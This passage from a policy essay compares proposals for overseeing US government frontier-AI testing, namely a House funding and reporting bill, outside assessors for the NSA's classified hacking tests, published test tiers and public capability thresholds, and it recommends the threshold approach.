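Congress is considering a mixture of input and output measures. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the centre $20 million a year and require an annual report to Congress on its budget, its staffing gaps, and the "goals, priorities, and metrics" for evaluating its work. FedScoop reported that the committee approved the bill unanimously. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a July hearing that the centre needs closer to $100 million.

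The bill's weakness is that it leaves publication of test results to the director's discretion. It would also stop the centre from releasing information that a developer had shared unless the developer agreed. Congress could therefore receive metrics chosen by the centre about tests that nobody outside it had seen. In the English health service, official figures were least reliable where nobody checked them.

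*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a check on the NSA's classified tests. The June executive order authorises the NSA's director both to set the standard for which models count as dangerously good at hacking and to decide which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody with the right expertise can then catch a mistake. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors, with government agencies keeping the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get models early.

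These research centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and an assessor might hesitate to embarrass part of the department that pays for its other work. The arrangement would still be much better than no check, particularly if the assessors also reported to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence.

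Two other proposals would give the public more to examine. Taylor wants CAISI to publish a tier of tests alongside its classified ones, built by engineers working inside the teams that develop the models. Taylor compares this with chip factories, which measure a wafer at every step instead of discovering a failure at the end. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests that officials keep their hacking tests secret but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so developers know whether the government will review a model. American export controls already use such public thresholds for chips.

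| Proposal | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's costing | The money and staff each task needs | No check on how well the centre spends the money |
| House bill | An annual report on budget, staff and metrics | The centre chooses the metrics and need not publish its tests |
| Federation of American Scientists | Expert outside checks on classified tests | The assessors depend on the Defense Department |
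| Taylor's public tier | Results that outsiders can check | Developers may train on public tests |
| Tech Policy Press's threshold | A list of models that should have been tested | No information about the quality of the tests |

The proposals are compatible, and the public threshold is probably the best value. It would cost almost nothing and reveal no attack methods. It would also fix the list of models the annual report must cover, which would make it much harder for the centre to raise its score by testing easy ones. The outside assessors could then repeat the tests on a few models from that list. The House bill could accommodate most of this, since it already requires the centre to publish a definition of the systems it covers within 180 days.
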